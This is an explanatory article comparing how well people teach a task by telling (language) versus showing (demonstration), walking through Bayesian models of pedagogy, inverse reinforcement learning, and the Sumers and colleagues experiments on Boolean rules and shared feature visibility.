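# Teaching by Telling and Teaching by Showing: Which Conveys More About a Task

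## What counts as telling and as showing, and how can the two be compared?

A teacher can tell a learner how to do a task by putting what she knows into words, or show him by acting it out while he watches. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example of teaching a friend how a rook moves in chess. The teacher can silently drag a rook along a row and then along a column, or she can say that rooks move along rows and columns. The sentence gives the friend the rule itself, while the demonstration gives him two moves from which he has to work out whether a rook may stop halfway, whether the black rook moves like the white one, and whether the piece could also have moved diagonally.

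Psychologists and roboticists both study how telling and showing differ. Psychologists want to know how people pass on skills and concepts, though they have mostly examined one form of teaching at a time, as Sumers and colleagues point out. Roboticists want machines that can learn from people what to do and what to avoid. Both are often interested in knowledge about value, such as which mushrooms to pick or which objects a robot arm should keep away from. Much of the direct evidence comes from games in which one player knows what the coloured shapes on a screen are worth and another has to collect them.

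Telling means teaching through natural language, typed or spoken. It includes both instructions, such as "pick that one", and descriptions, such as "the spotted ones are poisonous". Showing, or demonstration, means teaching by performing the task or presenting examples while the learner watches. A channel is the form in which the teacher's information reaches the learner, and the two channels can overlap. In *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019) imagine a parent on a forest walk who warns a child off pale, thin-legged mushrooms with a flat cap, and another who points at a mushroom and says it is one of the poisonous ones. The second parent also speaks, but her words only label the mushroom. The child has to learn everything else from the mushroom itself, so this counts as showing.

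A feature is a property of an object or situation that can bear on its value, such as colour or shape. A reward function is a rule that gives each object, outcome or behaviour a value. Researchers usually write it as a weighted sum of features:

R(x) = w·φ(x)

In this formula, x is the object, φ(x) lists its features (in the simplest case, 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it lacks it), and w lists each feature's weight, or how much it is worth. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. If green is worth 2 and stripes are worth −1, a plain green mushroom has the value 2 and a striped green one has the value 1. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for a mushroom-picking task like this one.

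A weighted sum can express a rule such as "pink is good, but only on circles" if the combination counts as its own feature. In *Show or Tell?*, an earlier paper with almost the same title as the chess paper, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) listed nineteen features for a game with very simple objects: four colours, three shapes and all twelve colour-shape pairings.

An abstraction, such as "rook", refers to a property or kind instead of a particular object. Without such a word, the chess teacher could still say that the piece in the corner moves along rows and columns, but the friend would have to guess which other pieces this applies to, and whether they include the opponent's piece of the same shape but a different colour. A teacher who demonstrates by hand has no equivalent of the word, because they can only move a particular rook.

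### Why a demonstration is evidence about a reward

Suppose a teacher picks up a pink circle. The learner knows that she wanted it, but not whether she wanted it because it was pink, because it was a circle, or because it was both. Each possibility corresponds to a different reward function, and each explains her choice. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour.

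To do this with probabilities, the learner needs a model of how rewards lead to actions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a robotics paper from MIT and New York University, uses a standard one in which the demonstrator is "noisily rational". The probability of a behaviour is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so better behaviour is likelier but mistakes still happen. The learner then weighs each candidate reward function by how well it predicts what the demonstrator did.

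How much a demonstration teaches depends a good deal on what the demonstrator passed over. Suppose the learner starts with three equally likely reward functions: one gives a point for anything pink, one for any circle, and one only for pink circles. If the teacher takes the pink circle and leaves a yellow square, that choice has the same probability under all three functions, e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, so the learner's beliefs don't change even though the demonstration was flawless. If the teacher leaves a pink triangle instead, the choice has a probability of 0.5 under the "pink" function and still about 0.73 under the other two. Belief in "pink" then drops from 0.33 to about 0.25, and belief in each of the others rises to about 0.37.

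Real tasks leave far more room for error. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. From one demonstrated path, the robot might infer that it should stay close to the person, avoid the laptop, do both, or simply move in curves. The simulation has only five features (the distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the tilt of the mug). Even so, because each feature can count for a path, against it or not at all, there are 242 different preferences.

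Words can be ambiguous too. In the same paper, the user may say only "Stay away", which doesn't specify what the robot should avoid. The speaker can fix this by adding "from the laptop". A demonstrator can rule out other readings only by finding or arranging a situation in which they would lead to different movements, and then demonstrating again.

Several demonstrations help because a learner can see what stays the same across them. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), features that people consistently optimize vary little from one demonstration to the next, while features that the demonstrations leave underspecified vary widely. Wide variation may mean that the teacher doesn't care about the feature, or that she cares but failed to show it, perhaps because the movement is physically hard or she had too much else to attend to. The robot in that paper therefore explains in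 words which features it is unsure of and asks for demonstrations that address them.

### What changes when the teacher is trying to help

So far the demonstrator has only been doing the task. Someone who wants to be understood may do it differently, so *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) separates intentional teaching from mere performance. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2021) describes a communicative demonstration as an ordinary act with something richer added. A pause or an exaggerated movement can carry meaning because both parties understand that the actor intends to convey something.

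Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, had already given this kind of mutual understanding a mathematical form, for teachers who choose examples. Write h for a hypothesis about what is true (a reward function, say) and d for the data that the teacher presents. The teacher follows this rule:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ (P_learner(h | d))^α

The left side is the probability that a teacher who knows h to be true will present d. The right side is the strength with which the learner would believe h after seeing d, raised to the power α. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so to get probabilities one computes the right side for every truthful choice of d and divides each result by the total. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful data. At α = 0 she picks at random among the truthful examples, at α = 1 she picks each in proportion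 to the belief in h it would produce, and as α grows without limit she always picks the best. Always picking the best relies on the teacher knowing exactly which hypotheses the learner is considering and how likely he finds each, so a weaker preference is safer when she is slightly wrong about these. Shafto and colleagues keep α at 1 throughout.

The learner applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's choice:

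P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

P(h) is the probability the learner gave hypothesis h before seeing the data. P_teacher(d | h) is the probability that a helpful teacher would present data d if h were true. The denominator sums over every hypothesis h′ the learner is considering, so that the learner's probabilities add up to one.

The two equations depend on each other because the teacher reasons about the learner and the learner about the teacher. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks truthful examples at random, compute what the learner would believe, recompute the teacher's choices from that, and repeat until the values converge. The starting point matters because, in general, more than one pair of strategies satisfies the equations.

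Shafto and colleagues work through a simple example, a line game in which a hidden segment covers one, two or three neighbouring positions on a three-position line, so six segments are possible. The teacher marks two positions as inside or outside the segment. If the segment covers the whole line, she has three truthful pairs to choose from. Marking the two ends as inside leaves only one possible segment, so the learner would give the true segment a probability of 1. Marking the middle and either end leaves two possible segments, so the learner would give the true one a probability of 0.5. With α = 1, the teacher therefore marks the two ends half of the time and each of the other pairs a quarter of the time.

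The learner gains in a different case. Suppose he sees the left end marked as inside and the right end as outside. The segment could cover the left position alone, or the left and the middle. If the marks were random, the two would be equally likely. But a teacher of the one-position segment had two better pairs available, each of which would have identified the segment, so she would choose this pair only a fifth of the time. A teacher of the two-position segment has no pair that identifies it, and would choose this one a third of the time. Bayes' rule therefore gives the longer segment a probability of 0.625, and further rounds of the same reasoning raise it. The learner has drawn information from what the teacher could have marked but did not. A learner who reasons this way, asking why the teacher chose this message or action over the alternatives, is called a pragmatic learner.

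The equations don't require d to be an example, and Moskvichev and colleagues extend them to words. They model a verbal explanation as a noisy transmission of the correct hypothesis. The teacher always sends the correct hypothesis, but the student may receive a different one, most likely one that sorts the examples in a similar way. The noise depends on a quantity they call verbal effort. At zero effort the student receives a random hypothesis, and at infinite effort exactly the right one. This puts telling and showing into one model, but they assume that a sentence can pick out a rule and don't explain how it does so, which is much of what makes telling interesting.

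### Three measures of success

Experimenters can test what a learner knows by asking directly. Sumers and colleagues (2023) asked each learner at the end of the game for the value of all eight possible objects, and allowed "don't know" as an answer. The number of correct answers measures transmission fidelity, which is how much of the teacher's knowledge the learner can reproduce. The answers also reveal which rule a mistaken learner has settled on.

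Another measure is the learner's score in the task itself. A cumulative score reflects the speed of learning, which a final test does not measure. If two learners end with the same knowledge, the one with more points probably acquired it earlier. Robotics papers often rescale the score to compare results across tasks. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* normalizes reward as (R − R_worst)/(R_best − R_worst), which is 1 for the best possible path and 0 for the worst.

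Finally, telling and showing can be compared by how well learners perform on new cases. In a study by Moskvichev and colleagues, participants learned to sort drawings of fish into two types, and the test included drawings they had not seen in training.

These measures can disagree because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes a method by which a learner matches an expert's performance even though the reward function it recovers differs from the true one. The learner's behaviour only has to produce about the same features, on average, as the expert's. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that identifying the reward uniquely is often unnecessary, because all the plausible candidates may lead to the same outcome. For example, if every pink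 object on a board is a circle and every circle is pink, a learner who thinks pink objects earn points and a learner who thinks circles do will collect the same things and get the same score. The survey would distinguish them, and so would a new board with pink squares. An experiment that reports only scores can therefore overstate how well a channel conveys the rule, and one that reports only a survey can miss that a learner with the wrong rule still does well.

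### What a fair comparison has to watch

If learners who are told about a task outperform learners who are shown it, the reason may be the words, or their teachers may have had more time. In the 2020 game of Sumers and colleagues, a demonstrating teacher replayed the level under the same eight-second limit as the learner, while a teacher who wrote messages could take as long as she liked and send any number of any length. Moskvichev and colleagues set no limit on words or examples, but they told their teachers to be concise and to use as few examples as they could. Both designs are reasonable, but the first measures what a channel can convey when people use it freely, and the second measures how much teachers need to say or show to convey a category.

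Telling and showing are hard to equalize. Ten seconds of typing and ten seconds of play have little in common besides their duration, and there is no obvious way to equate a word with a movement. Experimenters can at least record how long teaching took and how much the teachers wrote, and keep the rest of the game constant. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues kept the game constant by giving every pair the same ten maps, with the same values in the same places, so that movements were comparable across pairs. In the 2020 game, the demonstrator's points did not count, so she could deliberately pick up a worthless object if she thought this would teach something.

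What the teacher and learner can each see matters as much as time. In these games the learner sees colours and shapes, and the teacher sees what the objects are worth. A teacher can say "pink circles are best" only if they also see the colours and shapes. The 2020 experiment varied this by giving some teachers the learner's display next to their own and others only the values. If a comparison of telling and showing uses only one of these arrangements, its result applies to that arrangement, so readers need to know which one it was.

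Telling also has an advantage that no game can remove. Adults who share a language already agree on what "pink" and "circle" mean and have used such words for years, but they have no agreed code for a partner's movements in an unfamiliar game. Both games also made teaching one-way. The learner could not ask "which one?", so neither telling nor showing benefited from the questions and corrections that follow a misunderstanding in ordinary conversation.

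## Does telling teach more than showing?

In a 2023 study by Sumers and colleagues, learners learned more from telling than from showing. The advantage was slight for the simplest rules and grew as the rules became more complex. Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, had already designed an experiment to compare learning from language with learning from examples. Sumers and colleagues compared language with live demonstrations and varied the difficulty of the rule.

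### How the first experiment worked

Each pair played in a shared virtual space containing shapes worth either one point or minus one. The shapes were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. The learner started every round in the centre of the screen, with a cluster of five shapes in each corner. The learner had 30 seconds to study the map and then 8 seconds to collect shapes while the teacher watched. Both players then saw the learner's net score.

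In the telling group, the teacher then typed messages into a chat window, and the learner could not reply. In the showing group, she replayed the same map while he watched. After ten rounds, the learner took the exit test on all eight kinds of object.

Each pair used one channel and learned one rule. Of the 227 pairs, 208 finished all ten rounds, or roughly 35 for each combination of channel and rule. The researchers registered their sample size and analyses in advance, which left them less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Most teachers taught their partners something, whichever channel they used. Across all groups, the average score rose from −0.09 in the first round, about what random collecting would earn, to 3.30 in the tenth.

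### Rules of three levels of complexity

Sumers and colleagues made some rules harder than others using Boolean complexity, as catalogued by the psychologist Jacob Feldman. This is the length of the shortest logical formula that states a yes-or-no rule using only "and", "or" and "not", measured by how many times the formula mentions a feature. The measure has some psychological support. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* cites Feldman's finding that people need more effort to learn rules of higher Boolean complexity.

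The simplest rules in the game had a complexity of 1. "Pink objects are good" is an example, since it mentions one feature once.

The intermediate rules, such as "solid and pink, or hollow and blue", had a complexity of 4. Under this rule, neither colour nor fill is useful alone, because half of the pink objects are good and so are half of the blue ones. The learner has to consider the two features together.

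The hardest rules had a complexity of 6 and involved all three features. One rule of this type is "pink and either square or solid, or else blue, triangular and solid". The formula mentions a feature six times, and it makes four of the eight objects good.

Feldman's catalogue lists 6 for this type of rule, but the true minimum is lower, because "pink squares and solid triangles" picks out the same four objects and mentions a feature only four times. The rule is still more demanding than "solid pink and hollow blue", since the learner has to keep track of three features instead of two. But the numbers 1, 4 and 6 are safer as a ranking than as a measure of how much harder one rule is than another.

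### How large the difference was

Sumers and colleagues predicted the number of correct answers on the exit test with a logistic regression, a standard model for right-or-wrong outcomes. Learners in the telling group did better overall (β = 0.38, p < .0001). More complex rules lowered accuracy in both groups (β = −0.29, p < .0001), but the drop was steeper with showing than with telling (interaction β = 0.11, p < .001).

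These coefficients describe the odds of a correct answer, which are the probability of answering correctly divided by the probability of not doing so. The model codes telling as +1 and showing as −1, and it measures complexity from its average of 3.67. For a rule of complexity c, the coefficients therefore give:

log(odds with telling / odds with showing) = 2 × [0.38 + 0.11 × (c − 3.67)]

| Boolean complexity | Example of a rule | Odds with telling, as a multiple of odds with showing |
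|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pink | 1.2 |
| 4 | Solid pink and hollow blue | 2.3 |
| 6 | Pink squares and solid triangles | 3.6 |

An odds ratio of 3.6 is large. If learners taught by showing answered half of the questions correctly, those taught by telling would answer about 78% correctly. From the simplest rules to the hardest, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 59% with telling and about 86% with showing. The model fits a straight line through the three levels, so each ratio in the table is estimated from that line rather than by comparing two groups directly.

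Game scores followed a similar pattern. Telling therefore helped learners collect the right objects as well as answer questions about them.

### Why a shown learner may settle for the wrong rule

Suppose the teacher takes a solid pink square and a solid pink triangle and leaves a solid blue square. The learner assumes the teacher takes good objects and leaves bad ones. These choices fit "pink is good" and "solid pink and hollow blue are good" equally well.

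| Object | What the teacher did | If pink is good | If solid pink and hollow blue are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid pink square | Took it | Good | Good |
| Solid pink triangle | Took it | Good | Good |
| Solid blue square | Left it | Bad | Bad |
| Solid blue triangle | Not shown | Bad | Bad |
| Hollow pink square | Not shown | Good | Bad |
| Hollow pink triangle | Not shown | Good | Bad |
| Hollow blue square | Not shown | Bad | Good |
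| Hollow blue triangle | Not shown | Bad | Good |

The two rules disagree only about hollow objects, and the teacher hasn't covered any. A learner who prefers simple rules will infer that pink is good. He will get all eight objects right on the exit test if that rule is true, but only four, as expected from guessing, if the other rule is true.

There are many more candidates than these two. Eight objects can be sorted into good and bad in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and the three choices above are consistent with 2⁵ = 32 of them. The learner must choose among these using his prior beliefs. Suppose he considers a rule half as likely for each extra mention of a feature. He starts out thinking "pink" is eight times as likely as the four-term rule, and the demonstration doesn't change this ratio, because both rules predict the teacher's choices equally well.

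A teacher in the experiment wrote "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". A learner who reads this one sentence and trusts it has nothing left to infer about any of the eight objects.

### Did shown learners really simplify?

Sumers and colleagues expected learners taught by showing to make this kind of mistake instead of erring at random. They computed the Boolean complexity of each learner's answers on the exit test and compared it across the two channels, allowing for the complexity of the true rule. Learners taught by showing did give simpler sets of answers, by about half a unit. The effect is weak (β = 0.24, p = .045). If the channel made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 22.

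Ordinary mistakes could also account for part of the apparent simplification. If a learner gets one answer wrong on the complexity-6 rule, his answers always match a shorter formula, of three or five terms. He then appears to have simplified the rule when he may only have forgotten something, and learners taught by showing made more mistakes on hard rules. The intermediate rule gives cleaner evidence, because one wrong answer lengthens its formula from four terms to five. According to Sumers and colleagues, learners taught by showing simplified even the intermediate rules, while teachers in both groups struggled to convey the hardest ones.

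Sumers and colleagues raise the possibility that some teachers simplified on purpose, and at least one teacher did teach a simplified rule first. Teachers had an incentive to do so, since participants earned a bonus for points in the game. If the true rule is "pink squares and solid triangles", a learner who believes "pink" is right about six of the eight objects, and three of the four kinds of object they collect are good. For "solid pink and hollow blue", no single feature does better than guessing, so a teacher gains nothing by simplifying the rule. This would help explain why both groups did worse on the hardest rules, although the experiment can't separate what teachers left out from what learners failed to grasp.

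### Were the demonstrators poor teachers?

The gap would mean less if the showing group had played badly, but in the follow-up experiment by Sumers and colleagues, 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations (75%) earned the highest possible score for their map. That experiment used only the rules of complexity 1 and 4. The rate did not differ significantly between teachers who could see the objects' features and those who could not.

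However, a demonstrator can play well without teaching well. On the second map, demonstrators overwhelmingly collected five good objects in one corner and then headed for the next-best corner. A learner watching this sees which objects the teacher wanted, but the teacher left no others in that corner to compare them with. The learner also can't tell whether the objects in the other corners are bad or just too far away to reach in eight seconds.

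Even so, such a demonstration contains more evidence than the three choices in the worked example. Suppose that solid pink and hollow blue objects are good and equally common. Five good objects will include both kinds 15 times out of 16, and a single hollow blue one rules out "pink". Over ten rounds, an observer with perfect memory could probably have worked out the intermediate rule, but a human learner had to notice the relevant combinations in a few seconds of movement and remember them from one map to the next. Participants' own ratings fit this account, since demonstrators found the game easy with intermediate rules while their learners found it hard.

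The objection is partly right. The demonstrators were competent, but most of them did what a good player would do anyway, and a teacher who chose objects to help the learner might have taught more.

### What better demonstrations could achieve

How much a teacher gains by choosing her examples depends on what the learner already expects. If he considers all 256 rules equally likely, every object whose value he learns eliminates half of the remaining rules. The teacher then has to show him all eight objects, so choosing them carefully doesn't help. Searcy and Shafto (2014) therefore argue in *Learning biases for teaching boolean concepts* that teaching such rules by example requires the learner to have biases.

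A preference for simple rules is one such bias. If the learner always adopts the simplest rule that fits, the teacher can convey "pink is good" with two objects that differ only in colour. For example, she can take a solid pink square and leave a solid blue one. To convey "solid pink and hollow blue", she needs four objects of the same shape. She takes the solid pink and hollow blue squares and leaves the solid blue and hollow pink ones. The right rule has four terms, and no other rule with four or fewer terms fits all of these choices.

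The preference that misled the learner in the worked example therefore also lets the teacher convey a complex rule without showing him everything. This is hard in practice because she has to find these four objects on a map she didn't design and make it obvious that she is avoiding two of them and hasn't run out of time.

People adapt their behaviour when they know they are teaching. In a game of safe and dangerous tiles run by Ho and colleagues, teachers crossed a greater variety of safe tiles than people who were only playing, and a standard learning algorithm inferred the rewards better from the teachers' paths.

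*Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence that chosen examples help. The study asked 151 people to teach an apprentice which necklaces would sell in each of 18 villages. A necklace was a row of ten beads in two colours. Each village had three favourite motifs, patterns of two or three beads, and a necklace sold there only if it contained all three. The teacher knew the motifs but could convey them only by making one example necklace.

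Some necklaces fit far fewer wrong answers than others. For example, if the two colours are written as 0 and 1, the motifs might be 000, 11 and 001. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three, but 13 other sets of three motifs would also fit the first, compared with 46 for the second. A teacher who thinks about what the learner might wrongly conclude will prefer the first.

The teachers' necklaces were simpler than necklaces drawn at random from all the valid ones. Ham and colleagues measured simplicity by algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the sequence. They could only approximate this length. A model of a teacher who chooses examples to raise the learner's belief in the right answer also produced simpler necklaces than chance, although it was not programmed to. Human teachers made even simpler necklaces than the model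 and tended to lay out the motifs one after another from the left, as if they expected the learner to read the necklace like a line of text.

A second group of 295 people then tried to recover the motifs. Each saw necklaces from human teachers, necklaces from the model and random ones, without knowing which was which. They identified the most motifs from the human teachers' necklaces and the fewest from the random ones, so choosing examples with the learner in mind helps. They also did better with simpler necklaces.

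The learners still didn't learn much. Across all the necklaces, they identified an average of 0.99 of the three motifs, while naming three of the twelve possible motifs at random would average 0.75. They did poorly mainly because one necklace of this kind reveals little, not because they were inattentive. A simulated learner that applied Bayes' rule to each necklace, assuming the teacher had picked it at random, averaged only 1.17. Ham and colleagues did not include a telling group, but a teacher who could write would only have needed to list the three motifs.

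Better demonstrations could probably narrow the gap that Sumers and colleagues found, but would be unlikely to close it for complex rules in so little time. Demonstrations have better prospects when teachers can show more. *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), a Santa Fe Institute summary of work by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues, reports that words and examples worked equally well when teachers could produce as much as they wanted, but that words were more reliable when they could produce only a little. People in that work learned to sort pictures, so the result may not carry over to a game with moving players. A direct test would let demonstrators choose or arrange the objects themselves and compare their learners with learners who receive written messages about the same rules.

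### Which people and conversations the experiment left out

The learner could not speak, but the teacher watched him play before every message or replay, so she could see, for example, that he kept collecting hollow pink squares and respond to the mistake. Being able to ask questions, such as whether fill matters, might help a learner taught by showing most, since he has more rules left to choose between, but it might equally help a learner taught by telling who has misread a message. Sumers and colleagues point out that one-way communication also made it hard for partners to develop new words or signals. Two people who taught each other for weeks might agree that circling an object means "avoid this kind", and a demonstration could then express something that it couldn't in this game.

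The participants were also unusually well suited to written instructions. Sumers and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and required fluent English, residence in the United States, the United Kingdom or Ireland, and a 95% approval rating from earlier tasks. People who regularly take part in online studies have a lot of practice reading short rules on a screen and applying them. The result may not hold for adults who share no language, or for young children, who tend to teach by showing, according to earlier research that Sumers and colleagues cite.

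## What does telling depend on that showing does not?

To write a message such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", a teacher must be able to see which shapes are filled and which are pink, and the learner must see this too for the message to be useful. Sumers and colleagues suspected that telling did better than showing with complex rules because teachers could name such features, which a demonstrator can't do.

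If this is right, telling should stop working when the teacher can't see the features the learner sees. Showing should work about as well as before, because a demonstrator only has to know which objects are worth taking.

The hypothesis builds on *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), which argues that people who do something together, such as two pianists playing a duet, rely on a great deal of common ground: knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. Language depends heavily on common ground. Sumers and colleagues give the example of explaining general relativity to someone who knows hardly any mathematics or physics and so lacks the concepts that the words refer to.

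### Hiding the colours and shapes from the teacher

In the 2020 game, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen with twenty objects in four clusters of five. He had time to visit only one cluster, so he had to choose one and then decide which of its objects to collect. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles added points, squares subtracted them and triangles were worth nothing. An object's value also depended on its colour. For half of the pairs, pink circles were worth the most, at 8 to 10 points each, and for the other half yellow circles were.

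There were four groups of pairs, which differed in whether the teacher wrote messages or replayed the level after each of the ten rounds, and in whether the teacher saw only the values or also the learner's colours and shapes.

Sumers and colleagues added two groups of people who played without a teacher. One group saw colours and shapes, so their scores measure how much a player can learn from the points alone. The other group saw the values directly and had nothing to learn.

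The researchers recruited 547 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Of the 200 pairs, 167 finished all ten rounds, and the researchers removed three of these because one partner in each had not really taken part. Between 9% and 25% of pairs dropped out, depending on the group, but differences of this size could be due to chance (p = .13).

| Group | Pairs or players | Mean final score | Standard deviation |
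|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, values visible | 56 | 168 | 27 |
| Telling, teacher sees colours and shapes | 42 | 100 | 49 |
| Showing, teacher sees colours and shapes | 36 | 98 | 52 |
| Showing, teacher sees values only | 47 | 105 | 35 |
| Telling, teacher sees values only | 39 | 59 | 39 |
| Alone, no teacher | 55 | 59 | 49 |

When teachers couldn't see the colours and shapes, telling lost 41 points on average, its entire advantage over having no teacher. Showing gained 7 points, a change well within chance for groups of this size. The effect of hiding the features was therefore about 48 points worse for telling than for showing. The regression estimate of this difference has a standard error of about 14 points, so the true difference probably lies between 21 and 75.

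The learners' opinions followed the same pattern. On a six-point scale of helpfulness, teachers who wrote messages received an average of 4.83 if they could see the features and 3.83 if they couldn't. For demonstrators, the averages were 4.16 and 4.58, respectively. Even the lowest average, 3.83, is slightly above the middle of the scale, although the learners who gave it scored no better than people without a teacher. They may not have noticed that the advice was useless, or they may have given their partners credit for trying. Only 127 of the 164 learners answered the survey.

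This game supports one half of the hypothesis better than the other. Telling did depend on the shared view, but even with that view it did no better than showing (100 points against 98). This may be partly because many teachers who could see the features wrote about the most valuable circles first and mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless. A written rule conveys only what the teacher thinks to write down, whereas a learner watching a good player also sees that player skip the triangles.

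### From "pink circle" to "bottom right"

The messages show how telling failed. Sumers and colleagues filtered out very common words and sorted many of the rest into four kinds.

| Kind of word | Share of words when the teacher saw colours and shapes | Share when the teacher saw values only |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, such as "pink" | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| Shapes, such as "circle" | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Position and order, such as "bottom" or "first" | 5.3% | 19.2% |
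| Numbers | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Teachers who could see the features wrote general statements, such as "pink is high positive, turquoise circle is low positive", and almost never referred to a particular object. Their most common word pairs were "good job" (44 uses) and "yellow circle" (27). Teachers who saw only the values wrote about places on the screen or what the learner had just done, as in "first one was -7, the others were small amounts 2,1,1".

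To use that last message, the learner has to remember which object he collected first and what it looked like, then work out which of its features made it bad. The message amounts to a labelled example, like the poisonous mushroom that a parent points at, so the learner has to make the same kind of inference as he would from a demonstration. Another teacher's message, "Top left corner is the best", is even less useful because it leaves out what makes the objects there valuable.

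Most demonstrators played for the highest possible score, whichever display they had. Their points over the first nine rounds did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = .11), or from those of the people who played alone with the values visible (p = .35). The researchers also checked whether the rounds in which demonstrators played imperfectly were attempts to teach, but found no clear strategies, such as picking up a single object to reveal its value.

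The 2020 finding that showing is robust applies to people who teach by doing the task well. Hiding the colours and shapes did no harm because these demonstrators weren't using them. A demonstrator who chose objects to contrast their colours and shapes would need to see both. If they were hidden, she could only do the task well, as the others did.

### The same test with an exit survey

The second experiment in the 2023 study tested the hypothesis again, using the same objects and exit survey as the first. Sumers and colleagues again registered their sample size in advance and formed 298 pairs, 284 of which finished.

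Pairs differed in three ways. The teacher used messages or replays, and the rule had a Boolean complexity of 1 or 4. The teacher also either saw the learner's colours, shapes and fills, or saw only which objects were good. This makes eight groups of about 35 pairs each.

Every group conveyed the simple rules. With the intermediate rules, accuracy fell sharply in both showing groups and in the telling group whose teachers couldn't see the features. Learners whose teachers could write about the features were largely unaffected. Without the features, telling lost the advantage it had in the first experiment.

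In the regression on exit-survey answers, the interaction between channel and view is β = 0.34 (p < .001). Suppose that the model codes each of the two conditions as +1 and −1, as it did for channel in the first experiment. Letting the teacher see the features then raises the odds of a correct answer by a factor that is e^(4 × 0.34), or about 3.9, times as large for telling as for showing. (The 4 comes from moving two units on each of the two variables.)

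Pairs who used telling without features collected fewer points over the ten rounds than pairs who used demonstrations, even with the simplest rules. The learners in these telling pairs did well on the exit survey, so they probably reached the same knowledge later. A teacher who can't write "pink" may need several rounds of "first 3 positive" before her partner spots what the good objects have in common. On the same coding, the interaction for points (β = 4.13, p < .001) means that the features helped telling by about 16.5 points more than they helped showing. That is a large difference, given that the average learner earned 3.3 points in the final round of the first experiment. This analysis is simpler than the one the researchers had registered.

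### Why didn't teachers list every object?

A teacher who saw only the values still knew more than a demonstrator could show. A demonstrator visits one or two corners in eight seconds, while a writer has no time limit and could give the values of all twenty objects on the map. If the eight kinds of object are equally common, a map of twenty objects contains between seven and eight of the kinds on average. An attentive learner would therefore learn almost everything on the exit survey from two complete lists.

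One teacher specified every object in every round. Few others tried anything close, although teachers without the features wrote more text overall than teachers with them. Listing is laborious, and hard to do clearly when the objects have no names and sit in loose clusters. One teacher wrote "Top left the top 2 are negative", which covers only two objects. Working from text, the learner then has to match each value to the right object and compare the objects' features.

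Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern in a follow-up study that tested whether the layout of the objects was the real problem. Its maps had more spatial structure, which should make it easier to refer to particular objects. They also read the chat logs and found several teachers who hadn't understood that the learner saw something different, or who sent encouragement instead of information. Removing these teacher-learner pairs did not change the results.

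Limiting the chat to one direction probably mattered more here than anywhere else in the study, because a teacher who could ask "what do the good ones look like?" would soon have learned that they were all pink. The result therefore applies less to colleagues in the same room than to people reading a manual.

### Who has to do the thinking?

In 2020, Sumers and colleagues suggested that the burden of inference falls on the learner in showing and on the teacher in telling. A teacher who tells has to guess what the learner doesn't know and find words the learner will understand.

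Both partners in the 2023 study rated how difficult the game had been, which provided a way to check this. Most people found the game easy with the simplest rules. With the intermediate rules, the ratings differed strongly across channels, views and roles (F(7, 278) = 18.76, p < .0001).

| Channel and teacher's view | Teachers | Learners |
|---|---|---|
| Telling, features visible | Easy | Easy |
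| Telling, values only | Hard | Hard |
| Showing, either view | Easy | Hard |

The ratings for showing fit the suggestion well, but the ratings for telling fit only in part, because teachers who could see the features didn't find telling hard. Coming up with "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" takes a little thought, but far less than inferring the rule from a series of movements. When the features disappeared, telling became hard for both the teacher and the learner.

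Ratings like these don't measure how much mental work anyone did. They also cover the whole game, in which the two partners had different jobs. A demonstrator may have found the game easy because she judged her own playing and paid little attention to her partner's confusion. If so, the gap between the two ratings suggests that a person who teaches by showing may believe the lesson is going better than it is.

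### Shared features or shared knowledge?

Hiding the features kept the teacher from using words such as "pink". It also kept her from knowing the rule, since she could see which objects were good but not that they were the pink ones. Both experiments therefore leave open whether telling failed because the partners had no shared vocabulary for the objects or because the teacher had no rule to pass on.

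A different experiment could separate these. The researchers could show the teacher strange textures that neither partner has a word for, so that she knows the rule but has to invent a way to say it. Or they could tell her that pink objects are good while still hiding the colours from her. She could then write "pink", and the learner would presumably do well. If so, telling depends on the teacher knowing the rule in terms the learner can apply, and seeing the same screen is just the usual way she learns it.

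Showing requires less of the teacher than telling does. The demonstrator has to know which objects are good and be able to reach them, but the learner can describe them to himself in whatever terms he likes. This would make showing useful for teachers with skills they can't put into words, and for a robot that represents a scene differently from the person teaching it. In his dissertation abstract (Princeton University, *Ted Sumers FPO*, 2024), Sumers describes the experiments as revealing language's superior ability to convey abstract rules. The second experiment adds the condition that the teacher must have the rule in a form she can say.

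### Networks that invent their own code

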